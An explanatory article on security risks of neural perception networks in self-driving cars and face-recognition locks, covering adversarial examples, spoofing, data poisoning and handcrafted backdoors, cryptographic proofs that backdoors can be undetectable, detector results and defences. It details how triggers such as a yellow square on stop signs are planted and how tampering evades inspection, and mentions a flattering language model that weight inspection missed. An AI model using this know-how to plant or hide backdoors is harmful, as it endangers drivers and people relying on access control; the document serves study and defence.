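# Security risks of black-box neural networks in self-driving cars and face-recognition access control

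## How perception networks are used, and how they can be compromised

A perception model is a neural network that turns camera or other sensor data into labels, positions or identities that the rest of a system acts on. Cars use these models to find traffic signs, lanes and pedestrians. Phones and door controllers use them to compare the face in front of a camera with one on file. Because the brakes or the lock respond to the model's output, a person who can manipulate that output does not need to tamper with either. A hijacked perception model is one whose output an outsider manipulates, either through behaviour hidden inside the model or through carefully crafted inputs.

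Security engineers have dealt with tampered software for decades. Neural networks add another difficulty because their behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the network will do on every input.

### From a stop sign to the brakes

Sign reading is already common in new cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence that at least 13 use a windshield camera to read signs.

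Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stop sign and its camera captures a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the frame contains about 6.2 million numbers. A neural network called a detector takes these numbers as input and outputs a rectangle around the sign, along with a score for every kind of sign on a fixed list. Some detectors locate and label the sign in a single pass, which is fast. Others first propose promising regions and then run a classifier on each, which tends to be more accurate.

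The scores come out of a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer of the network takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds further constants called biases, and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function φ:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the image and $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$. The last step, the softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs add up to one. Raw scores of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield" become 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The software picks the largest and passes on "stop, 0.91". Engineers call the 0.91 a confidence, but it only reflects how the scores compare with one another, and a network can output 0.99 for a label that is plainly wrong.

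Ordinary code then takes over. It might require the network to report a stop sign with a confidence above 0.5 in several consecutive frames before it calculates the braking. To stop from 13.9 metres per second within 40 metres, the car must slow by about 2.4 metres per second every second. In many cars, the system only shows an icon on the dashboard, and the driver does the braking. Wang and colleagues name Tesla as a maker whose cars try to react to signs automatically. If the network had output "speed limit" instead, the braking code would still have run without a fault, and the car would have driven on.

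### From a face to an open door

A face-recognition network does not usually pick a name from a list. It computes a face embedding, a list of numbers that serves as a position in an abstract space, and other code compares that position with a stored one. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, described an influential version from Google with 128 numbers per face. They trained it on triplets of pictures: an anchor $a$, another picture $p$ of the same person, and a picture $n$ of somebody else. Training adjusts the weights until, as far as possible,

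$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 + \alpha < \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the network and α is a safety margin, which they set at 0.2. In words, two pictures of one person should lie closer together than pictures of two different people, with some room to spare. A new user can then enrol without any retraining, since the network only has to place the new face somewhere in the space.

A toy embedding of three numbers shows how a phone decides whether to accept a face. The phone has stored (0.6, 0.8, 0) for its owner. When the owner looks at it again in different light, the network outputs (0.8, 0.6, 0), at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² + 0² = 0.08. When a stranger picks up the phone, the network outputs (0.6, 0, 0.8), at a squared distance of 0² + 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. With a threshold of 1.1, the value that separates all the example pairs in a figure in *FaceNet*, the phone accepts the owner and rejects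 the stranger. Other systems use a similarity score, where a higher value means a closer match. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.96 for the owner and 0.36 for the stranger, and the same threshold becomes a similarity of 0.45. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) describes this second form of verification, in which the system accepts a face if the similarity exceeds the threshold.

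Products follow the same basic steps with better sensors. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map, captures an infrared image, transforms both into "a mathematical representation", and compares it with the one the owner enrolled.

People have to choose the threshold, and the choice is difficult. In the toy example, raising it from 1.1 to 1.3 lets the stranger in, while lowering it to 0.05 locks the owner out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots the threshold against the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts when nobody is trying to deceive it. Buyers can use the plot to choose a rate that suits their purpose. In one analysis, NIST used a threshold that gave a rate of 0.00003 on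 a set of police photographs, or three wrong acceptances per 100,000 comparisons. NIST also warns that the rate varies with the ethnicity, age and sex of both people in a comparison, so a single threshold does not protect everybody equally.

### Why nobody can read the weights

A programmer writing a stop-sign detector by hand would write rules about red areas with eight corners, and a colleague could read those rules and correct a faulty one. A trained network contains no such rules. Its makers choose the layout (how many layers, how large, which φ), but a training algorithm sets all the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the errors on a collection of labelled examples.

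The larger of the two main designs in *FaceNet* has 22 layers and 140 million parameters, about 137 million of them in two layers near the end. Anyone with the file can print every parameter and follow every multiplication for a given photograph. Opacity here means that reading the parameters still does not tell a person what the network will do on untested inputs. Testing every input is infeasible, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels per value, can take about 10^7,398 forms.

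Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, have made some progress, but as of late 2025 *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) judged that their work was still limited to "toy models or small fragments of larger neural networks". A different approach, which appeared in 2026, is to give a large language model the raw weights and ask what the network does. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the game that each of four small networks had learned. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a result by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which relays the MIT figures, Astra failed in all four attempts to pick out a small language model that tended to flatter when it had only the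 weights. It succeeded when given a tool for looking at the model's internal activity while running.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the most detailed test on image networks. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text. Claude correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, and it found which outputs belonged together, but it made mistakes about what the outputs represented. It described a network that sorted satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and named the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed shuffled the order of the labels in another network, Claude found the groups in their new places but misnamed all nine pairs of classes it interpreted, apparently because it remembered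 the usual order of a famous dataset.

These were mostly single runs, with one model and no tools, not even a calculator, so they are weak evidence of what a better-equipped reader could do. But the runs failed at working out what a pattern in the numbers responds to in the world, which an auditor looking for hidden behaviour needs to do. The *FaceNet* network is also about a thousand times larger.

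### Two meanings of "black box"

When people call neural networks black boxes, they often mean the opacity just described, which affects everyone, even the networks' makers. Security researchers mostly use the term to describe how much access a person has. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and observe outputs but doesn't have the weights, while someone with white-box access has the full description of the network, including the weights. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) adds grey-box access, which falls between the two, such as when an attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

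A network can be a black box in one sense but not the other. A car maker's engineers have white-box access to their sign detector but still find it opaque. An outside researcher who buys the car faces the same opacity and also cannot open the detector's file. Wang and colleagues had to treat commercial sign readers as inaccessible because the makers do not publish them and no general method exists for reconstructing them.

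Keeping a network's weights secret offers only limited protection. NIST describes attackers who train a substitute network, craft an input that misleads it, and then try that input on the real target, where it sometimes also works. Others query the target directly and adjust the input based on its responses. The recent techniques in NIST's survey typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Three ways to get a wrong answer

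A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in the network. It stays dormant on ordinary inputs and appears when the input contains a secret trigger, which may be a pattern, an object or some other feature. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced this attack, set out what the attacker needs. Write $F^*$ for the network that honest training would have produced, $F^{adv}$ for the tampered one, and $P(x)=1$ for "image $x$ contains the trigger". The tampered network must reach the accuracy that the buyer demands on the buyer's own test images, and

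$$P(x)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max F^{adv}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F^*(x)$$

where $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants and arg max stands for picking the class with the highest score. The attacker has to act at two separate times: before the network goes into service, to plant the behaviour, and again while it is in use, to get the trigger in front of the camera. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs.

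An adversarial example is an input crafted to make an untampered network err. An attacker with white-box access can use the same mathematics as training, but to change the pixels so that the error grows rather than the weights so that it shrinks. Without access to the weights, the attacker can use queries or a substitute network. These attacks happen after deployment, and the attacker only needs to control what reaches the camera, for example by putting stickers on a road sign.

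Gu and colleagues called such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". They also expected, with good reason, that backdoors would remain possible even if those bugs were fixed. Neural networks normally learn to recognise particular properties of an input and treat that input differently. A backdoor relies on this same ability, so it is not a malfunction that better training would remove.

A presentation attack, or spoof, shows the face sensor a photo, screen, mask or other imitation of an enrolled person. The attacker needs a likeness of that person and a moment alone with the sensor. The attack can succeed even when the matching network works correctly, because a good photograph of the enrolled person yields an embedding close to that person's own, and the comparison does not test whether a living person is present. Manufacturers therefore add separate checks. Apple's *Facial matching security*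 mentions an additional neural network trained to resist photos and masks.

These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. NIST classifies cases in which people held masks or pictures up to an identity-checking service as "evasion", the heading it also uses for adversarial examples. It also describes printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Although the wearer presents the frames to a sensor, they belong with adversarial examples because they exploit the network's arithmetic and do not imitate anyone's face. When a source gives a figure for attacks on face recognition, it is worth checking which kind of attack the source counted.

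### Where a backdoor can get in

An attacker can compromise a network through its training data. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) gives the standard example, in which an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labeled "speed limit", to thousands of correctly labeled pictures of traffic signs. Training then links the square to "speed limit" just as it links the octagon to "stop". The attacker needs to influence only what data the maker collects, and doesn't need access to the network or the maker's computers. Makers often collect data from public sources, and NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

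Outsourced training gives the attacker much more freedom. Training is expensive, so a company may send its data and the layout of its network to a cloud service and get the finished weights back. A dishonest service can add training samples, alter the settings of the training algorithm, or set the weights by hand. Only the layout is hard to change, because the customer specified it and would notice.

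Many companies download a network that someone else has trained, then retrain part of it for their own purpose. A longer version of the *BadNets* paper, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports that two popular online libraries of such networks had security holes that would have let an attacker swap in a different network during the download. Retraining may not remove a backdoor that was already in the network. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes a backdoor designed to stay incomplete in the downloaded network and become active only after a customer builds a new sign classifier on top of it.

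Finally, someone can alter the weights after an honest training run. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an insider who edits the weights file directly, and a middleman who buys clean training from a reputable service and modifies the model before reselling it. Neither needs the training data. A company that has vetted its data and its training service therefore still has to account for everyone who handles the file afterwards.

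NIST considers attacks on training difficult to carry out in practice, because they require control over the training process, and outsiders rarely have it.

Ordinary malware can enter a system by some of the same routes as a backdoored network, but it must contain malicious instructions. Malware authors disguise these, sometimes very well, but an analyst who isolates them can usually tell what they do, such as copying passwords and sending them elsewhere. A backdoored network has the same layers as a clean one and performs the same operations in the same order. Only the weights differ, and they also differ between two clean training runs. A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed the file since the maker signed it, which helps against a dishonest insider or a hijacked download but not against a backdoor that was already there at signing. Gu and colleagues ended their summary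 by calling for tools to inspect networks as programmers inspect software. Whether such tools can exist even in principle is partly a mathematical question.

### Two basic measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that a network gets right. Attack success rate is the share of manipulated inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wants. Suppose a buyer tests a sign classifier on 1,000 ordinary photographs and it gets 970 right, a clean accuracy of 97%. A classifier that hasn't been tampered with gets 972 right. The difference is well within chance, so the buyer sees no reason for suspicion. The attacker then takes 200 pictures of stop signs, each with the trigger, and the first classifier labels 190 of them "speed limit", an attack success rate of 95%. The untampered classifier gives that label to two of the same pictures, or 1%.

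The buyer could have tested the network on a million ordinary photographs without learning anything more about the backdoor, because none of them contained the trigger. Clean accuracy and attack success rate are measured on different sets of images, so a network with a high value for one can have any value for the other.

In face recognition, the counterparts of clean accuracy are the false match rate and the false rejection rate. Google's Android Developers Blog (2018) pointed out that neither accounts for an active attacker. A phone with a false match rate of three in 100,000 can still unlock for a photograph of its owner. Android therefore added a separate measure, the spoof acceptance rate, which Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* defines as the chance that the system accepts a previously recorded, known good sample.

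## What mathematics says about finding a hidden backdoor

Suppose a company buys a sign classifier and tests it on 10,000 ordinary photographs set aside for testing, and the network classifies them all correctly. If its true error rate on such photographs were $p$, the probability of no errors would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. That probability falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the network misclassifies fewer than 3 in 10,000 such photographs.

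Like clean accuracy, this figure applies only to photographs like those in the test, not to photographs with a trigger. The test is unlikely to include the trigger by accident. If one ordinary photograph in 100 million contained it, a test of 10,000 photographs would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it.

The company could also try to guess the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels in a small image of 32 by 32. Each pixel can have about 16.8 million colours, which gives roughly 10^65 patches, and each patch fits in 900 positions, so there are about 10^68 combinations. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26. If the patch had to be black and white, there would be only 460,800 combinations, and a laptop could check them all. But the attacker doesn't have to use such a patch. The trigger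 can also be a pair of glasses or a faint change to the whole picture.

The count above rules out only exhaustive search, which nobody uses in practice. The usual method is trigger inversion, which starts from an arbitrary pattern and uses optimisation to improve it until it changes the network's answer. Ruling out every clever search takes a different kind of argument. Cryptographers have experience with such arguments because the security of a secret key depends on the same sort of claim.

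### What "undetectable" means

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable when the detectors of the day missed it, and then somebody built a better detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the word a precise meaning. They start with an honest training procedure that returns a classifier $h$ with two possible outputs, −1 and 1. The attacker has a procedure that returns a tampered classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input $x$ and compute a slightly different input $x'$ such that

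$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The trigger can therefore be different for every input, unlike a yellow square that works on any stop sign.

Cryptographers usually define undetectability with a game. A referee flips a coin to decide whether to give an inspector a clean network or a backdoored one, and the inspector guesses which it is. The inspector's advantage is $|2\Pr[\text{correct}]-1|$, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the networks get larger. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger.

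A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient inspector can distinguish the tampered network from an honest one using only queries. It is white-box undetectable, which is much harder to achieve, if the same is true even for inspectors who can read the network's architecture and weights. In both cases, the tampered network must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise an inspector could detect the tampering by measuring accuracy.

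### A signature hidden in the input

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) explains the black-box case with a deliberately flawed design. Changing the last binary digit of a pixel value alters its brightness by 1 part in 255, which nobody can see. A tampered network could check whether these last digits match a password. If they do, it outputs whatever label the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. If the password has 128 binary digits, each random image a tester sends has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of containing it. The design is flawed because anyone who reads the network's code will find the password, and anyone who learns the password can trigger the backdoor on any image.

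Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the password with a digital signature. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the construction places a signature checker next to the original classifier and treats each input as a message with a signature attached. Only a valid signature activates the backdoor, so an observer who has collected many triggered inputs still can't make a new one without the secret key.

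The method works on any classifier, and the attacker doesn't need the training data. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester who can only send inputs will find an input on which the tampered network and the original differ. But the signature checker is in the weights, and Eggen and colleagues point out that someone who inspects them can easily discover it. A car maker that has the weights of its sign reader is therefore better placed to find the backdoor than a researcher who can only show signs to the car.

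Attacks through a camera are also harder in practice, because a signature normally fails if a single digit is wrong. An attacker who uploads image files can set the digits exactly, but a sticker photographed in changing light can't reproduce them unless the attacker finds an encoding that can still be read after being photographed.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

For the white-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues used simple networks whose first layer is random. One of their two constructions uses Random Fourier Features, a method that draws the first layer at random, keeps it fixed, and fits only a weighted sum on top. The attacker runs this method faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves detecting a repeating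 pattern along a secret direction in noise. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers already rely on being hard.

The other construction is easier to picture. It uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. An honest trainer draws the weights $g_i$ of each unit from a standard normal distribution. The attacker chooses a secret direction $\nu$ in which most entries are zero, and draws the weights from

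$$g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I_d + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top})$$

The weights vary somewhat more along $\nu$ than they should, and $\theta$ controls how much more. An ordinary input has only a small component along $\nu$, so the extra variation looks like noise. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of $\nu$ to the input, which raises the activity of the hidden units enough to change the label.

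Detecting such a direction is called the Sparse PCA problem. Suppose $\nu$ has 512 entries and 22 of them are not zero. An inspector who knew which 22 could combine them and notice the excess variation. Without that knowledge, there are about 2 × 10^38 sets to consider. That count doesn't prove that no shortcut exists. Computer scientists believe there is none because Sparse PCA is linked to planted clique, the problem of detecting whether somebody has hidden a group of mutually connected points in a large random network. They have tried hard to solve planted clique efficiently and failed, but nobody has proved it impossible.

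Under these assumptions, no efficient inspector can reliably find the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The result also makes it harder to certify that a network has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor under that method, there is also a tampered classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can tell it from a robust one.

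These white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and random weights. The networks that recognize signs and faces have many layers, and nearly all of their weights are learned in training. Most later work is an attempt to close that gap.

### Networks that are scrambled before release

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to networks of any depth and any training method, but only under the strong assumption that all makers, even honest ones, obfuscate their networks before releasing them, for instance to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one an obfuscated version came from. They convert the network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscate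 the circuit, and convert it back into a network.

If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) both exist, the attacker can plant a signature-style backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. Candidate obfuscation methods exist, but they are far too slow for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical".

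The tampered network is indistinguishable only from an honest network that has been scrambled in the same way. A buyer such as a car maker can therefore easily avoid the theorem's conditions by insisting on an ordinary, unscrambled network.

### A sparse change to an ordinary image classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attack networks that somebody has already trained in the normal way. They leave most of the network alone and change only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the image's features into scores. Each column of weights $w$ that they alter becomes

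$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

Here $s$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, $\xi$ is a random number that sets how strongly the column responds to $s$, and $\eta$ is ordinary random noise, called dither. Adding a faint, computed pattern to an image pushes its features along $s$. The altered columns pass this signal on until it raises the score of the label the attacker wants.

Choudhary and colleagues add the dither for their proof. A trained network has one particular set of weights, so there is no obvious collection of honest networks to compare it with. They create one by adding only the dither to the original weights, giving $w + \eta$. They prove that this noisy copy labels nearly all inputs the same way as the original, provided the original usually picks its label by a clear margin and the noise is small enough. Distinguishing the tampered network from the noisy copy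 is then a Sparse PCA problem.

They tested the attack on three kinds of network and three sets of small images, repeating each test ten times. One set contains 43 types of traffic signs, and the table shows the average results for that set. The last column gives the attack success rate after 20 more rounds of training on about 390 clean images.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
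|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

On everyday objects, the attack succeeded on average at least 93% of the time, but it was less reliable on signs. Its success rates on signs had standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points, so an attacker could easily get a poor result on a single attempt.

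Three published detectors did badly. Averaged over all nine combinations of network and dataset, the advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. Because the measure ignores the sign of the difference, a detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would score about 0.16 on ten pairs. In most cases, FeatureRE flagged either every network or none. UNICORN did better for some combinations, such as Vision Transformers trained on signs, where it flagged five of the ten tampered networks and none of the ten noisy copies.

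However, the proof doesn't seem to guarantee that the tampering in the experiment is undetectable. On pictures of house numbers, the tampered ResNet-18 averaged 85.2% accuracy, while the noisy copy kept the original's 94.3%. The inspector in the game can use test images, so measuring accuracy would often be enough to identify the tampered network.

The size of the planted signal is another reason for doubt. Sparse PCA is believed to be hard when $\theta$, the strength of the signal relative to the dither, is well below $k\sqrt{\log d / t}$, where $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in $s$, $d$ the number of features and $t$ the number of altered columns. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features, 22 non-zero entries and ten classes, this threshold is about $0.8k$. The experiments with that network used values of $\theta$ between $419k$ and $1{,}164k$. Choudhary and colleagues answer that the ratio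 doesn't grow with the size of the layer, which is what matters for a theorem about ever larger networks. But at these values, someone with the original weights could find the backdoor with simple arithmetic, because the dither adds about 512 units to the squared length of a column's change and the planted signal adds at least 9,200 on average. A buyer wouldn't normally have the original weights, but the proof is supposed to hold even for an inspector who does.

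Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison because honest makers don't release networks with this noise added. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy's origin doesn't matter, because the copy behaves like the clean original and a detector that flags it has therefore raised a false alarm. This is right for a detector that must judge every possible network correctly, but a buyer doesn't need one. If no honest supplier ever adds such noise, the buyer can reject every network that has it without rejecting any from honest suppliers.

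### Directions that are already there

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference, but they offer no proof. They observe that a network that can tell two classes apart must contain an internal direction that leads from one to the other. They find that direction with a simple statistical model, keep only its largest entries, and amplify it in the weights of one layer. They then compute an image pattern that pushes inputs along it. Afterwards, they merge the extra layer they used into the output layer, so the finished network has the same structure as a clean one.

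To detect the change, an inspector would have to decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this is infeasible in practice. They tried the attack on a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer and report high success rates with a negligible loss of accuracy. None of the five defences tested, including pruning, added noise and Neural Cleanse, stopped the attack without making the network unusable. This evidence is experimental, so other defences might still work.

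Their idea also makes it harder to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example. If every trained network already has directions that an attacker can exploit, the tampering makes an existing weakness easier to use, so an inspector looking for structure the attacker added may not find any.

### Two inputs that look the same to the network

In all the constructions so far, a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that instead lets an attacker make a large change to the input and leave the output almost unchanged.

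The result applies to deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

The attacker first picks a secret list $z$ of plus and minus ones, and then draws the rows of $A$ at random, subject to the condition that each row nearly cancels against $z$. A row with four entries shows how this works. If the row is (0.9, −0.4, 1.1, 0.2) and $z$ is (1, −1, −1, −1), the products are 0.9, 0.4, −1.1 and −0.2, which add up to zero. Adding $z$ to any input therefore leaves the result for this row unchanged:

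$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

The later layers receive almost the same numbers, so they produce almost the same output. Anybody can try all 16 lists of signs when there are four entries, but 784 entries allow about 10^236 lists, and a single list has to cancel against every row at once. Finding one that works nearly as well is infeasible if lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

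Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the honest and tampered networks is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any inspector can have, even with unlimited computing power, so the result is a stronger kind of guarantee than one that limits only efficient inspectors. The bound is also nearly the best possible for this construction, because an inspector can get an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ just by summing the squares of the first layer's entries.

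They also measure how much the key helps. A backdoor's strength is the distance between the closest pair of outputs that an outsider can produce, divided by the distance between outputs that the key holder can produce. The backdoor is useful only if this ratio is above one. They point out that the 2022 backdoor for Random Fourier Features fails this test, because someone without the key can efficiently find a closer pair than the key holder can. The strength of their own backdoor grows like $2^{n/m}$, divided by $\sqrt{nm}$ and by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances.

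For a demonstration, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel greyscale pictures of clothes. The network turns each picture into an embedding, and a simple classifier using these embeddings reached about 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% after they compressed the range of greys to make room for a more visible version of $z$. With some settings, the embeddings of a picture and its altered version were orders of magnitude closer together than those of two pictures of the same type of garment.

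The first layer in this demonstration had 256 rows, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57, which is not close to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't calculate the actual distance. The formula for the strength also guarantees little at this size, since $2^{n/m}$ is about 8 and $\sqrt{nm}$ is 448. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constants, but they suggest that the proof doesn't establish much about a network this small.

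In separate tests on single matrices with 100 columns, the planted list cancelled to about 10^−10, while the best of three search methods reached between 0.03 and 0.13. This gap is a strength of roughly a billion. But the statistical guarantee no longer holds when the cancellation is this exact, and Bogdanov and colleagues can only suggest that the remaining differences are too hard to find in practice.

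This result does not give an attacker a way to unlock somebody else's phone through face recognition. For a given picture $x$, the attacker can only produce the partner $x+z$, which has the same embedding but is the same picture with a fixed pattern added. To impersonate a chosen person, the attacker would need a photograph of one face to have the same embedding as a photograph of another, and the difference between two such photographs is not $z$. Bogdanov and colleagues leave stronger forms of control as an open question. They mention that other researchers have made two selected people indistinguishable to a face-recognition network by editing its last layer, but without a general proof that nobody can detect the edit.

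Most face-recognition and sign-reading networks don't meet the constraints. Training changes their first layer, as it did in *FaceNet*. An ordinary classifier must also reduce its data to a few scores at the end. Any layer that does this maps some very different inputs to the same output, which the second constraint forbids.

### How far the proofs reach

If the hardness assumptions are true, these results mean that no efficient program can correctly determine, for every network, whether it has a backdoor. A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that a network has none. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept some risk.

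The proofs assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers and follows a specific procedure, so they don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. An attacker who adds images of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data will usually be detectable, because such data tends to leave statistical traces inside the network. Experiments, such as the blind trials in the US government's TrojAI programme, are needed to measure how often detectors find ordinary backdoors.

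The proofs also restrict the inspector, who has the network and can run it but doesn't see the attack. A guard who notices somebody holding a strange pattern up to a door camera has information that the inspector in the proofs lacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways a buyer might make a backdoor harmless, even if the buyer can't tell whether the network has one.

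The trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. Since the white-box attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, the proof has to cover those as well. The buyer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one follows the protocol. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also helps only a buyer who knows exactly which procedure to run and is just renting computers, because a company that pays for somebody else's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

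Another option is to train the network a little further on clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor can survive this. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, the outcome depended on the network and the images. Retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor in the small convolutional network for traffic signs, but in the same type of network trained on everyday objects, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. That network's accuracy on clean images rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one round, close to the original 80.2%, so a buyer who saw only the accuracy would think the repair had worked.

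The buyer can also add random noise to every input before it reaches the network, which may mask the trigger. This works if the buyer knows how large the trigger's changes can be. But an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design the trigger to withstand it. In the worst case, the noise needed to stop the backdoor would ruin the network's answers on ordinary inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) instead uses the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. Suppose the right answer for a number $x$ is the remainder of $3x$ after division by 101, and a tampered program gives it for every $x$ except 7, where it outputs 50 instead of 21. To get the answer for 7 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for the answers for 47 and 40, which are 40 and 19. The difference is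 21, the correct answer. Each question is random, so the chance that either one hits the bad input is about 2%. The user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result, without ever learning whether the program had a backdoor.

The trick works because a simple rule connects the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for others. Nobody knows such a rule for photographs. Adding a random image to a picture of a stop sign produces a meaningless image, and its label doesn't help identify the sign.

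## Laboratory experiments with planted backdoors in sign and face recognition

The proofs described so far concern attackers who choose a network's weights, or the random numbers used to produce them, with mathematical care. Most experimenters have used a cruder method, mixing falsely labeled pictures into the training data and letting ordinary training plant the backdoor.

Gu and colleagues first planted backdoors in networks that read handwritten digits. A network trained only on unaltered pictures read 99.5% of the digits correctly. They then added copies of training pictures with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark, and gave the copies a false label. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Every network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the test pictures with the bright pixel, while the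 error rate on ordinary pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Poisoning 10% of the training set was enough to plant the backdoor.

### A stop sign with a yellow square

For road signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of an image and then classifies them. Both steps rely on convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image to compute features such as edges and shapes. The detector classifies each region as a stop sign, speed-limit sign, warning sign or no sign. The training data came from a collection of 8,612 pictures of American signs.

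The researchers tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. To poison a picture, they copied it and pasted the trigger onto the sign, scaling the trigger to the sign's size. They couldn't match the sign's angle because the dataset doesn't record it. They labelled each stop sign with a trigger "speed limit". The table shows how often the networks classified ordinary signs correctly and, in the last column, how often they classified a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign.

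| Network | Stop signs | Speed limits | Warnings | All signs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
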